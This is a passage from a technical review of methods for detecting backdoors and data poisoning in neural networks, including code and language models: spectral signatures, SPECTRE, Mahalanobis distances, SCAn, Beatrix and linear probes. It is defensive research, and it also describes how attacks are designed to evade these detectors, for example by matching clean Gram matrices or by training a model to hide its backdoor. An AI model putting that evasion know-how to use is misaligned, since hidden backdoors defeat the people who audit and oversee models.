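The pooled covariance also explains how the method fails. Suppose the clean samples have variance λ₁ in their widest direction and a smaller variance σ_Δ² along the shift, and that the two directions are at right angles. Poisoning raises the variance along the shift to σ_Δ² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The top direction v follows the shift only if this exceeds λ₁, that is, if

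ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > λ₁ − σ_Δ².

Otherwise v follows the direction in which the clean samples vary most. The poisoned and clean groups then have the same mean along v, so the outlier score doesn't measure the shift between them. If the clean standard deviation is again three times as large in that direction as along Δ, the shift has to exceed 17 standard deviations (measured along Δ) at ε = 2.9%, or 10 at 9%, for v to follow Δ. A shift of six is already enough for a boundary to separate the two groups almost perfectly.

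The figures for birds give a rough estimate of where this happens in a real network. The clean variance was about 285 in the widest direction and, judging from the poisoned singular value, about 90 along the shift. If the shift kept its length, v would point along the widest clean direction again once there were fewer than about 230 poisoned images.

Hayase and colleagues found a similar limit using trucks labelled as deer. With 500 poisoned images, removing the highest scorers and retraining cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%, and with 125 it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. They explain the rise by noting that the method had removed clean images, which increases the poisoned share of the class. They attribute the method's failure to the small variance of clean images along the shift.

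Some defenders therefore combine the score with another method. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) adds activation clustering to catch samples that may not appear as strong spectral outliers.

### Using several directions

A direct repair is to score each sample on the top k directions instead of one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did this for networks that read the body of a computer program and predict its name. Their triggers were pieces of code that never run, in some attacks drawn at random from a grammar so that they differed between samples. They argued that such structural changes can affect many directions of the representation. If V holds the top k singular vectors as rows, the score is

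s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂,

the length of the sample's projection onto the space those vectors span. With k = 1 this is the square root of Tran and colleagues' score and ranks the samples identically. Because these networks output sequences of words, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi could not assume a known target class. They centred and scored the whole training set together, so ε in their study is the overall poison rate.

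In several of their experiments, the score detected few poisoned samples at k = 1 and many more at higher k. The improvement was not steady. They chose k = 10 as a compromise between performance and computing time.

Using more directions does not always help, because each new direction may contain part of the shift but also adds clean variation. Suppose poisoning shifts samples by six clean standard deviations along a direction with variance 1, while nine other directions each have variance 9. A score that adds the squared projections on all ten directions averages 82 for clean samples, with a standard deviation of 38. The shift raises the average by only 36, and the poisoned samples barely stand out because the nine wide directions dominate the sum.

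Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested seven values of k from 1 to 50, two networks for computing the representations, and two removal percentages on newer code models. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, the usual settings were not the best, and the best ones lowered the attack success rate after retraining by a further 42 percentage points on average. One attack still succeeded every time under the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time under the best ones. No single configuration was best in every scenario, and a defender would have to find good settings without seeing these results.

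Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned samples removed correlated only weakly with the attack success rate after retraining. Their attacks succeeded every time at a 1% poison rate. Removing four fifths of the poison from a dataset with a 5% rate leaves about 1%, so the backdoor may still work fully.

Using more singular directions cannot help if the representations of poisoned and clean samples hardly differ. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) examined attacks without an explicit trigger and reports a best F1 score of only 0.34, even with 20% of the data poisoned. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. On entirely clean data, the detector still flagged about a tenth of the samples.

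### SPECTRE: removing the clean variation first

SPECTRE, a method from Hayase and colleagues, rescales the directions in which clean samples vary widely. A defender who knew the clean covariance could whiten the data, rescaling it linearly so that the clean samples have variance 1 in every direction. In the ten-direction example, the clean score would then average 10 with a standard deviation of 4.5. The shift would still add 36, which would now be eight standard deviations instead of less than one.

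The defender has only the pooled data, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, an algorithm designed to recover the mean and covariance of the majority even when a fraction ε of the samples is arbitrary. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the pooled data would give that data variance 1 in every direction, including the one stretched by the poison, so there would be no top direction. The theory behind the robust estimator assumes that the clean data are Gaussian.

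The estimator also needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 clean images per class, far too few for 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE therefore first projects the class onto its top k singular directions, then estimates the clean mean and covariance, whitens the data and scores each sample.

If k is too small, the projection may discard the shift, and no later step can recover it. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the estimate. In experiments by Hayase and colleagues, a fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Their method instead tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening. This removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case, close to what they achieved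 by choosing k with oracle labels.

SPECTRE's outlier score adapts quantum entropy scoring, from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. A score based on the top direction misses outliers at right angles to it, while one based on a vector's length misses a group whose members all lean slightly the same way but are individually no longer than normal samples. Quantum entropy scoring compromises between the two by choosing weights that favour directions with high variance, with an entropy term that rewards spreading the weight over many directions.

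Let h̃ be a whitened representation and Σ̃ the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over the class. SPECTRE's score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1)).

Here exp is the matrix exponential, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃, which equals the largest variance in any direction. The score is a weighted average of squared projections, in which a direction with variance λ has a weight proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1)). The most stretched direction therefore has e^α times the weight of an unstretched direction, where λ = 1.

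The parameter α has two limiting cases:

- At α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is ‖h̃‖²/k, the squared length divided by the number of dimensions.
- As α goes to infinity, only the top direction v counts and the score becomes (v · h̃)², Tran and colleagues' score applied to whitened data.

Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which makes the largest weight about 55. If one of 50 directions is stretched and the rest are not, that direction gets just over half the total weight. The next table shows how many poisoned images remained after they removed the highest-scoring images. Two of the attacks used several trigger patterns, which weakens the spectral signature.

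| Poisoned images | Trigger patterns | Left at α = 0 | Left at α = 4 | Left at α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Even after whitening, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of the 500 poisoned images in the attack with the most poison. Hayase and colleagues explain that a strong signature occupies several directions and a weak one only a few. The length of the whitened vector is therefore a good score for strong signatures, and the top direction is a good score for weak ones.

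The robust covariance estimate helps remove poisoned images, separately from the score. With 250 images and a single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 131 poisoned images without whitening, 203 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 249 with the robust one. These results did not include a proof that the whole procedure works. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later proved a guarantee for a defence built on SPECTRE, but only in a simplified setting.

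### Why raw scores are not comparable between models

An outlier score is a squared projection on the top singular direction v, so the mean score of a class is its variance along v, which is the largest eigenvalue of the class's covariance. Some studies compare this mean between networks, but it can be large without any poison. In Tran and colleagues' table, the clean birds have a mean score of about 285 and the clean cats about 207.

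The score also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every representation by c multiplies every score by c². Many networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In such a network, doubling all the weights and biases that produce the penultimate layer and halving the weights of the final classifier makes every outlier score four times as large without changing any predictions. The ranking within a class doesn't change, so the method still works inside a single network.

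Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks*, using handwritten-digit classifiers that run on simulated quantum circuits. They treat a score close to the clean reference value as evidence that an attack is hard to detect.

| Network | Outlier score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.122 | – |
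| Q-DIBA (their attack) | 0.101 | 97.93% |
| Watermark | 0.168 | 7.96% |
| BadNets | 0.205 | 2.77% |
| QFGSM | 0.288 | 55.45% |

BadNets scores 68% above the clean reference although its backdoor hardly works, so the score can't be much of a measure of a learned backdoor. It may instead reflect the visible trigger or ordinary differences between trained networks. Q-DIBA scores below the clean reference. The reference contains no poisoned group, so the lower score can't mean less separation, and the variance along v must differ for some other reason. These scores don't establish that Q-DIBA is hard to detect, though it may well be. AUROC within the target class of each network would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on scale.

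Whitening also removes the scale, so Hayase and colleagues can compare classes within a network. They identify the target class as the one with the highest mean quantum entropy score, which was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, this rule always produces a target class, even if the whole dataset is clean.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, instead divide the top eigenvalue by the sum of all the others. Scale does not affect this ratio, but the shape of the clean data still does. The ratio failed to flag either of their two BadNets models, even though both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. This may be weak evidence against the ratio, because their protocol gives each detector the network and a set of clean data. If the spectral test used only those data, no poisoned samples contributed to the covariance.

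A third option is to replace each score with its percentile rank within the class, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* does. Every class then has the same spread of ranks, which removes differences in scale but also the information about which class has unusual outliers. Even a perfect ranking within the target class gives an AUROC below 1 over the whole training set, because the top clean samples in other classes rank as high as the poisoned ones. The table compares the study's results with this maximum AUROC, calculated from the class sizes.

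| Dataset and poison rate | Class poison fraction ε | Highest possible AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.851 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.778 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, almost all of the score's apparent decline at higher poison rates comes from the ceiling, and the ranking inside the target class stayed nearly perfect. On CIFAR-10, the measured values imply an AUROC inside the target class of about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. The 0.58 is a real failure, caused by squaring. When half the class is poisoned, the pooled mean lies midway between the two groups, so poisoned and clean samples are equally far from it and get similar scores however large the shift is.

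## Mahalanobis distances and tests for two groups

K-means and the top singular direction both follow the directions in which clean samples vary most, even when a trigger moves samples along a direction in which they hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the data's own spread. Researchers use the name for two different quantities. One is the distance of a single sample x from the clean mean μ,

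M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

where Σ is the clean covariance. The other is the distance between the means of the two groups,

D = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

Only D requires the poisoned mean, which has to come from oracle labels or a fitted split.

Suppose the clean samples have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. They form a long, narrow cloud, with variance 1.9 along the diagonal where the coordinates are equal and 0.1 perpendicular to it. The point (2, 2) lies on the cloud's long axis, and (1, −1) lies on its short axis.

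| Point | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance M |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | √8 = 2.8 | √(8/1.9) = 2.1 |
| (1, −1) | √2 = 1.4 | √(2/0.1) = 4.5 |

The two distances rank the points in opposite order. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is unusual.

M(x) is the Euclidean length of x − μ after whitening with the clean covariance, so neither M(x) nor D depends on the scale of the activations.

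### A large D does not guarantee a large M(x)

If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, D determines how well any detector can do. Projected on a direction w, the two means are wᵀΔ apart and each group has variance wᵀΣw. The best direction is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, for which both of these equal D², so the means are D²/√(D²) = D standard deviations apart. In the same units, the difference between a random poisoned and a random clean sample has mean D and variance 2. It is positive with probability

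AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 0.92 for D = 2 and 0.98 for D = 3. No other score computed from the representation does better, because this projection ranks samples in the same order as the ratio of their likelihoods under the two groups.

M(x) doesn't use the direction of the shift. For a clean sample in d dimensions, M² is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, with mean d and variance 2d. For a poisoned sample the mean is d + D² and the variance 2d + 4D². The shift therefore raises the score by

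D²/√(2d)

clean standard deviations, and the AUROC is about Φ(D²/(2√(d + D²))). With D = 4 and 512 dimensions, the best direction gives an AUROC of 0.998 and the full distance only about 0.64.

M(x) also responds to how widely the poisoned samples spread. If they have their own covariance Σ_P, their mean squared distance is

D² + Tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_P).

A poisoned group with high variance can therefore have large distances without any mean shift, and one with low variance can have smaller distances than the clean samples. In the silhouette example with 512 equal directions, the poisoned group had a tenth of the clean variance and was 16 clean standard deviations away. Its mean squared distance is 256 + 51 = 307, compared with 512 for clean samples. A defender who flags large distances would rank nearly all the poisoned samples as more normal than the clean ones.

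### Which samples supply the covariance

Trusted clean data are the simplest source, but defenders usually have few of them. Using the suspect class itself means using the pooled covariance Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, which reduces the squared distance between the groups to

D² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)D²),

which can never exceed 1/(ε(1 − ε)). At ε = 2.9%, a poisoned group at D = 20 appears only 5.7 away, and no group can appear further away than about 6. When a third of the class is poisoned, the limit is 2.1.

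Individual samples are harder still to detect. The mean squared distance from the pooled mean, computed with the pooled covariance, is larger for poisoned samples than for clean ones by at most (1 − 2ε)/(ε(1 − ε)). This bound is 33 at ε = 2.9% and 1.5 at ε = 1/3, while the squared distances of clean samples have a standard deviation of about 32 in 512 dimensions. This is an example of masking, in which outliers distort the estimates used to detect them.

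Robust estimators, like the one in SPECTRE, reduce masking. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses Mahalanobis distances to detect machine-written text, false statements, watermarks and manipulated inputs, but not backdoors. It estimates Σ with the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the h samples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and discards the rest. Setting h to about half the samples protects best against contamination, while 75% gives more precise estimates when contamination is mild. A second version discards individual coordinates instead of whole samples.

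A third source for estimating Σ is the samples from all classes together. If the defender first subtracts each class's mean, the other classes dilute the poison in the target class. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2.9%, this raises the limit on the apparent distance from about 6 to about 19. The method assumes that all classes vary in the same way. Some detectors instead subtract a single mean for all classes, so Σ also includes the differences between classes. A poisoned sample halfway between two classes may then look normal because it is close to the overall mean, even though no clean samples lie there.

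### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

A Mahalanobis distance divides by the estimated variance in every direction, including directions where the estimate is far too small. With 1,000 samples in 512 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances range from about 0.08 to 2.9. Dividing by the smallest would make the squared distance along that direction about twelve times too large. With fewer samples than dimensions, some estimated variances are exactly zero and the estimated covariance matrix Σ has no inverse.

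This also makes new clean samples look abnormal. In the same example, the 1,000 samples used for the estimate have a mean squared distance of about 512 from their mean, while new clean samples average about 1,050. A defender who chose a threshold using the original 1,000 samples would flag nearly all new clean inputs.

The calculated D can also be large when the two groups don't differ. If 150 clean images are picked at random from a class, labeled poisoned and compared with 5,000 other clean images from that class in 512 dimensions, the calculated D will be about 2, although the true value is 0. A reported D of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without the sample sizes and the dimension.

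Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, used

Σ_β = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I.

This gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance at β = 0 and a rescaled Euclidean distance at β = 1. To choose β, they split their clean data in two, estimated the mean and covariance on the larger part, and looked for a value at which a statistical test found no significant difference between the two parts' scores. They chose 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 0.7 for text and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet.

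Shrinkage also reduces the extra weight given to directions in which clean samples vary little. If the clean variance along Δ is 1% of the average, β = 0.5 raises it to about half the average and cuts the squared distance about fiftyfold. The best β for a stable estimate may therefore not be the best for finding poisoned samples.

### Detecting triggered inputs with clean data alone

In Xian and colleagues' setup, the defender has a trained network and 1,000 clean samples, but no training data. The defender scores each new input by its squared distance from the clean mean, using Σ_β. The mean and covariance are computed across all classes, so the results show how unusual triggered inputs look among clean inputs in general, not how far they lie from the target class.

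The table shows AUROC for six of the ten image attacks tested, along with a Euclidean distance baseline. The two sample-specific attacks use a different trigger for each image. TaCT works only on chosen source classes, and its designers intended it to reduce separation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: Euclidean / Mahalanobis | Traffic signs: Euclidean / Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
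| Dynamic (sample-specific) | 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| SSBA (sample-specific) | 0.67 / 0.97 | 0.22 / 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.41 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.99 |
| SIG (clean-label) | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.32 / 0.76 |
| TaCT | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.71 |

An AUROC of 0.22 means the Euclidean baseline usually ranked triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. Taking the covariance into account raised the AUROC to 0.99 for the same attack. The improvement was much smaller for TaCT on traffic signs.

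Xian and colleagues report that β made little difference, which holds for most attacks. On traffic signs, however, raising β from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67 for TaCT and from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG. Less shrinkage (a smaller β) helped in the hardest cases, as one would expect if the shift lies in narrow directions.

Their theory supports a different score from the one they use. It assumes Gaussian clean data with mean 0, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector γ to every input. The best score for an input z then increases with

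zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ) = 2γᵀΣ⁻¹z − γᵀΣ⁻¹γ,

which is a projection on the best direction. In practice the defender doesn't know γ, so Xian and colleagues keep only the first term, the distance from the clean mean. This adds noise from all d dimensions, which the optimal score avoids.

They also prove a limit on the false positive rate for any continuous score, if new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the clean sample. To keep that rate below α with probability 1 − δ, the defender sets the threshold at the quantile 1 − α + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the n clean scores. With 1,000 samples, α = 5% and δ = 5%, that is the 99.3rd percentile. The proof does not guarantee how many triggered inputs the detector will catch.

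### SCAn: testing a class for two groups

A defender with the training data can ask whether a class fits two groups better than one. SCAn, the detector of Tang and colleagues, does this with a covariance shared by all classes. It treats each representation as the sum of a class identity μ_t and a variation e,

r = μ_t + e.

For faces, the identity is what makes a person recognisable, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that e has the same Gaussian distribution in every class.

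1. The defender estimates the covariances of the identities and variations from clean data, using expectation-maximisation. This algorithm alternates between estimating the two components of each representation and updating their covariances. The covariance of the variations, S, is the one that SCAn uses to measure distance.
2. In each class of the suspect data, they assign the samples to two groups at random and estimate the group means μ₁ and μ₂.
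3. They project the samples on S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), divide them at the midpoint between the two means, and re-estimate the means. They repeat this until the groups stop changing.
4. They compare the fit of one group with the fit of two.

The third step is nearly the same as k-means on whitened data, so the minimum shifts given earlier for k-means apply to D. High-variance directions unrelated to the trigger no longer matter.

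The statistic for the fourth step is twice the log of the likelihood ratio,

J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)],

where the sum runs over all samples in the class, μ_t is now the mean of the whole class and μ_j is the mean of the sample's own group. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, showed what this measures when the assumptions hold and the fit finds the true groups. Suppose there are n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned samples, N in total. The clean mean lies (n₂/N)Δ from the class mean and the poisoned mean lies (n₁/N)Δ from it. Fitting two means removes these displacements, so

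J = n₁(n₂/N)²D² + n₂(n₁/N)²D² = (n₁n₂/N)D².

J therefore depends on both the distance between the groups and their sizes. In a class with 5,000 clean samples, either 50 poisoned samples at D = 10 or 1,000 at D = 2.4 would give a J of about 5,000, although only the first group is well separated. Anyone using J to compare attacks should first divide it by n₁n₂/N.

A clean class also gives a positive J, because the algorithm can always cut it in half. For a Gaussian class, J is roughly 0.64N, so large classes score higher than small ones even without poison. To find classes that stand out, SCAn subtracts the median J of all classes from each class's J, divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median distance from that median), and flags classes that score above e², about 7.4. This can't work if most classes contain poison.

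Tang and colleagues tested SCAn against TaCT on 1,376 traffic-sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks. At thresholds that caught 95% of infected classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes, while Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% and 21.1%, respectively. Against ordinary attacks, neither method raised false alarms at that detection rate, so the shared covariance made the most difference where separation was weak.

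SCAn also worked when up to 17% of each class in its supposedly clean data was poisoned. Natural subgroups raised the scores of clean classes above what the model predicts. In a face dataset, classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, but well below the infected ones.

SCAn's dependence on group size matters when inputs arrive one at a time. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise further ones. Ma and colleagues object that an attacker could have got past an authentication system dozens of times by then.

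### When the groups differ in more than their means

Ma and colleagues' main objection is that sample-specific triggers produce a smaller difference in means, and that clean and poisoned samples then no longer follow Gaussian distributions with equal covariance. In their normality tests, about 60% of the network's features were not Gaussian.

The normality result is weaker evidence than it seems. Features from ReLU activations are never negative, so they can't be exactly Gaussian in any class, yet SCAn still works well against ordinary triggers. SCAn's failure is more likely due to the smaller mean difference and unequal covariances.

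Beatrix, their own detector, uses features that also capture differences in covariance. At a chosen layer, let v be a matrix with one row per channel and one column per image position. The Gram matrix

G = vvᵀ

contains the product of every pair of channels, summed over positions. Ma and colleagues also raise the activations to higher powers p before multiplying, then take the p-th root of the result. In most experiments they use powers up to four.

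The products in xxᵀ help because their mean is uuᵀ plus the covariance, so it can differ between groups that have the same mean u. For example, if clean samples are split evenly between −1 and 1 and poisoned samples between −3 and 3, both groups have mean 0 and D is zero. The squares are 1 for every clean sample and 9 for every poisoned one, so they separate the groups completely.

Beatrix compares each Gram matrix entry with its median over about 30 clean images of the same class. Values within ten median absolute deviations count as normal, and the score averages how far the others fall outside that range. The defender uses this score to split the inputs assigned to a class into two groups, then tests whether the groups come from the same distribution.

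That test uses the maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel k(x, y) = exp(−b‖x − y‖²) gives the similarity of two samples, where b sets how quickly it falls with distance. For groups P and Q,

MMD² = mean k within P + mean k within Q − 2 × mean k between P and Q.

The maximum mean discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it requires no Gaussian model or covariance estimate. Ma and colleagues add penalty terms for small or unequal groups, then look for outlying classes with the same rule as SCAn.

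The next table gives F1 scores for identifying infected classes, for triggers shared by all poisoned images and for sample-specific ones.

| Detector | Traffic signs: shared / sample-specific | CIFAR-10: shared / sample-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 92.5% / 11.1% | 79.1% / 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% / 36.9% | 91.4% / 47.1% |
| Beatrix with a Mahalanobis test | – / 75.0% | – / 15.4% |
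| Beatrix | 96.8% / 91.1% | 92.7% / 90.9% |

The Mahalanobis variant is the most informative comparison because it changes only the test between the two groups. It detected one of the ten infected CIFAR-10 classes, while the kernel test detected all ten. With only ten networks, these detection rates are imprecise, and a poor covariance estimate could explain some of the drop.

Mahalanobis distances can still detect sample-specific triggers despite these failures. Xian and colleagues measured AUROCs of at least 0.97 on both sample-specific attacks in their table, including the one behind the F1 scores above. Their score uses only the clean distribution, and it rises when poisoned samples spread more widely, even if the means are close. SCAn has to find two groups with different means and equal spread. The studies also trained different networks, and Xian and colleagues ranked individual inputs,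 while the SCAn study identified infected classes.

Attackers can also make Gram features less useful for detection. Ma and colleagues trained networks to make poisoned images match the Gram matrices of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a moderate setting reduced the share of triggered images that Beatrix caught from 87.2% to 51.7%, at a 1% false positive rate. The network still classified 89.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. A stronger setting cut detection to 14.0% but also reduced clean accuracy to 69.5%.

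### Language models

In language models, defenders can measure M at many layers. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) uses clean text to choose the three layers where classes are most distinct, estimates one mean and one shrunk covariance for each, and combines the three distances. It also adds a second score, which is the largest singular value of the layer-to-layer changes divided by the sum of all their singular values.

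Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and tested four attacks on four models with a film-review dataset. The new detector's AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, while that of DAN, an older detector that uses distances at all layers, ranged from 0.55 to 0.93. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Mahalanobis distance, because the new detector also selects layers and includes the second score.

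*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested language models fine-tuned with backdoors of increasing complexity. For a simple trigger, Mahalanobis distance and the other representation-based detectors all exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 after 4,096 training samples. On a harder backdoor, Mahalanobis distance stayed close to chance, even though the model had learned the behaviour well. A third model, trained to hide the backdoor from such detectors, followed the trigger in all 100 tests, and all of the detectors performed worse.

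## Linear probes and distances along the classifier's own directions

The direction that best separates two Gaussian groups with the same covariance is Σ⁻¹Δ, but calculating it requires a good estimate of the covariance. An evaluator with oracle labels can instead learn a direction by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that tells poisoned from clean samples. The probe gives each representation r a score

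s(r) = w · r + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "poisoned". The evaluator trains the probe on some of the samples and tests it on the rest.

There are three common ways to choose w:

- The difference of means sets w to the mean poisoned representation minus the mean clean one.
- Logistic regression treats s(r) as the log of the odds that the sample is poisoned, and picks the w and b that make the true labels most likely.
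- A support vector machine looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin on either side, with a penalty for samples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side.

In the two-group model with Gaussian groups, the true log odds are a linear function of r with weights Σ⁻¹Δ, so logistic regression finds the best direction with enough data. The difference of means needs far fewer samples but ignores the covariance. Suppose poisoning shifts samples by 3 along each of two directions, and the clean standard deviation is 1 along the first and 3 along the second. Projected on the difference of means, the groups are 1.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. Along the best direction, they are 3.2 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.99.

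### What a good score shows

A high score on held-out samples shows that some direction separates the groups, but they may not look like two clusters even along that direction. In the Gaussian model with ε = 2.9%, a histogram of the class along the best direction has a second peak only if the means are at least about 3.8 standard deviations apart. At 3.3 standard deviations, the AUROC is already 0.99, but the poisoned samples only thicken one tail of the clean distribution.

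A method that doesn't use labels may also fail to find the direction. When Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE, it removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of six ordinary attacks. But it removed only 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch, two attacks designed to reduce separation, even though the poisoned and clean images still differed.

The network may not use the direction that the probe finds. A representation can contain information that has no effect on the network's output, and training a probe doesn't involve that output.

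### Accuracy when poison is rare

With 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, a probe that labels every image clean is 97.1% accurate, and a useful probe may be only slightly more accurate. If the two groups are two standard deviations apart along the best direction, the most accurate boundary is right 97.5% of the time but detects fewer than a quarter of the poisoned images. A boundary midway between the means detects 84% of them, but its accuracy drops to 84%.

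Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the probe's accuracy on poisoned samples with its accuracy on clean ones. A probe that always answers "clean" then scores 50%, and one that uses the midpoint boundary scores 84%. AUROC, which is 0.92 in this example, doesn't depend on a boundary.

Neither measure shows how many of the flagged samples are clean. When the groups are three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.98, but a cut-off that catches 95% of the 150 poisoned images also flags about 440 clean ones.

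### Separating random labels

A probe with many coordinates and few samples can separate groups that don't differ. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted how many ways of dividing N points into two labelled groups a flat boundary can reproduce. If the points are in general position (in a plane, no three on a line), the number in d dimensions is

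2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 2ᴺ labellings in total. Four points in a plane have 16, of which a straight line can reproduce 14. The two exceptions, for points at the corners of a square, give opposite corners the same label.

A linear boundary can reproduce every labelling of N samples in d dimensions if N is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them if N is 2(d + 1). If an evaluator balances the groups by picking 150 clean images to match the 150 poisoned ones, a probe in 512 dimensions can separate the 300 images perfectly whatever their labels are.

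Using all 5,150 images helps less than Cover's formula suggests. The formula counts all labellings equally, and most of them divide the points about evenly. A linear boundary can more easily reproduce labels that mark only a few points. For Gaussian data, it can usually separate 150 randomly chosen points from the other 5,000 once there are about 585 dimensions, while an even random split requires about 2,570.

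The next table extends the earlier example, in which 150 clean samples among 5,000 others were randomly labeled "poisoned". It gives a probe's performance on its own training data when all the samples are Gaussian. The probe uses the estimated Σ⁻¹Δ, and the three dimensions are those of Qi and colleagues' networks.

| Dimensions | Apparent distance between the groups | AUROC on training samples | AUROC on new samples |
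|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.7 standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Held-out samples expose the problem, but a small test set gives a noisy result. If the test set contains 30 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04.

Control labels are another remedy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from a language model's representations. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that predicts the random labels nearly as accurately as the grammatical property is mostly memorising. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

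For a backdoor, the equivalent control is to label 150 randomly chosen clean images as poisoned and repeat the whole procedure. This control should score about 0.5 on held-out data, so it is most useful for checking results measured on the training samples.

Another control is to run the same images through a network trained without poisoned data. The poisoned images in Tran and colleagues' experiment are photographs of airplanes labeled as birds, so a probe could separate them from real birds almost perfectly even in a network with no backdoor. A probe may also detect the trigger in a clean network's representations. A high probe score is therefore evidence about the backdoor only to the extent that it exceeds the clean network's score.

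### Support-vector histograms

Qi and colleagues used oracle labels to fit a support vector machine, then plotted a histogram of each sample's signed distance from its boundary, (w · r + b)/‖w‖. Poisoned and clean samples still differed under the two attacks designed to reduce separation, but they were much closer together than under the ordinary attacks. They leave open whether an attacker who can only poison the data could make the two groups completely indistinguishable.

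The remaining difference is hard to interpret from the histograms because they show the same samples that determined the boundary. Even random labels would produce some difference, about 0.7 standard deviations in the 64-dimensional network of the main experiments. A histogram of held-out samples would settle whether the real difference is larger than that. The distances are also in the units of each network's activations, so comparing two networks requires dividing each network's distances by the standard deviation of its clean samples.

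### Probes on language models

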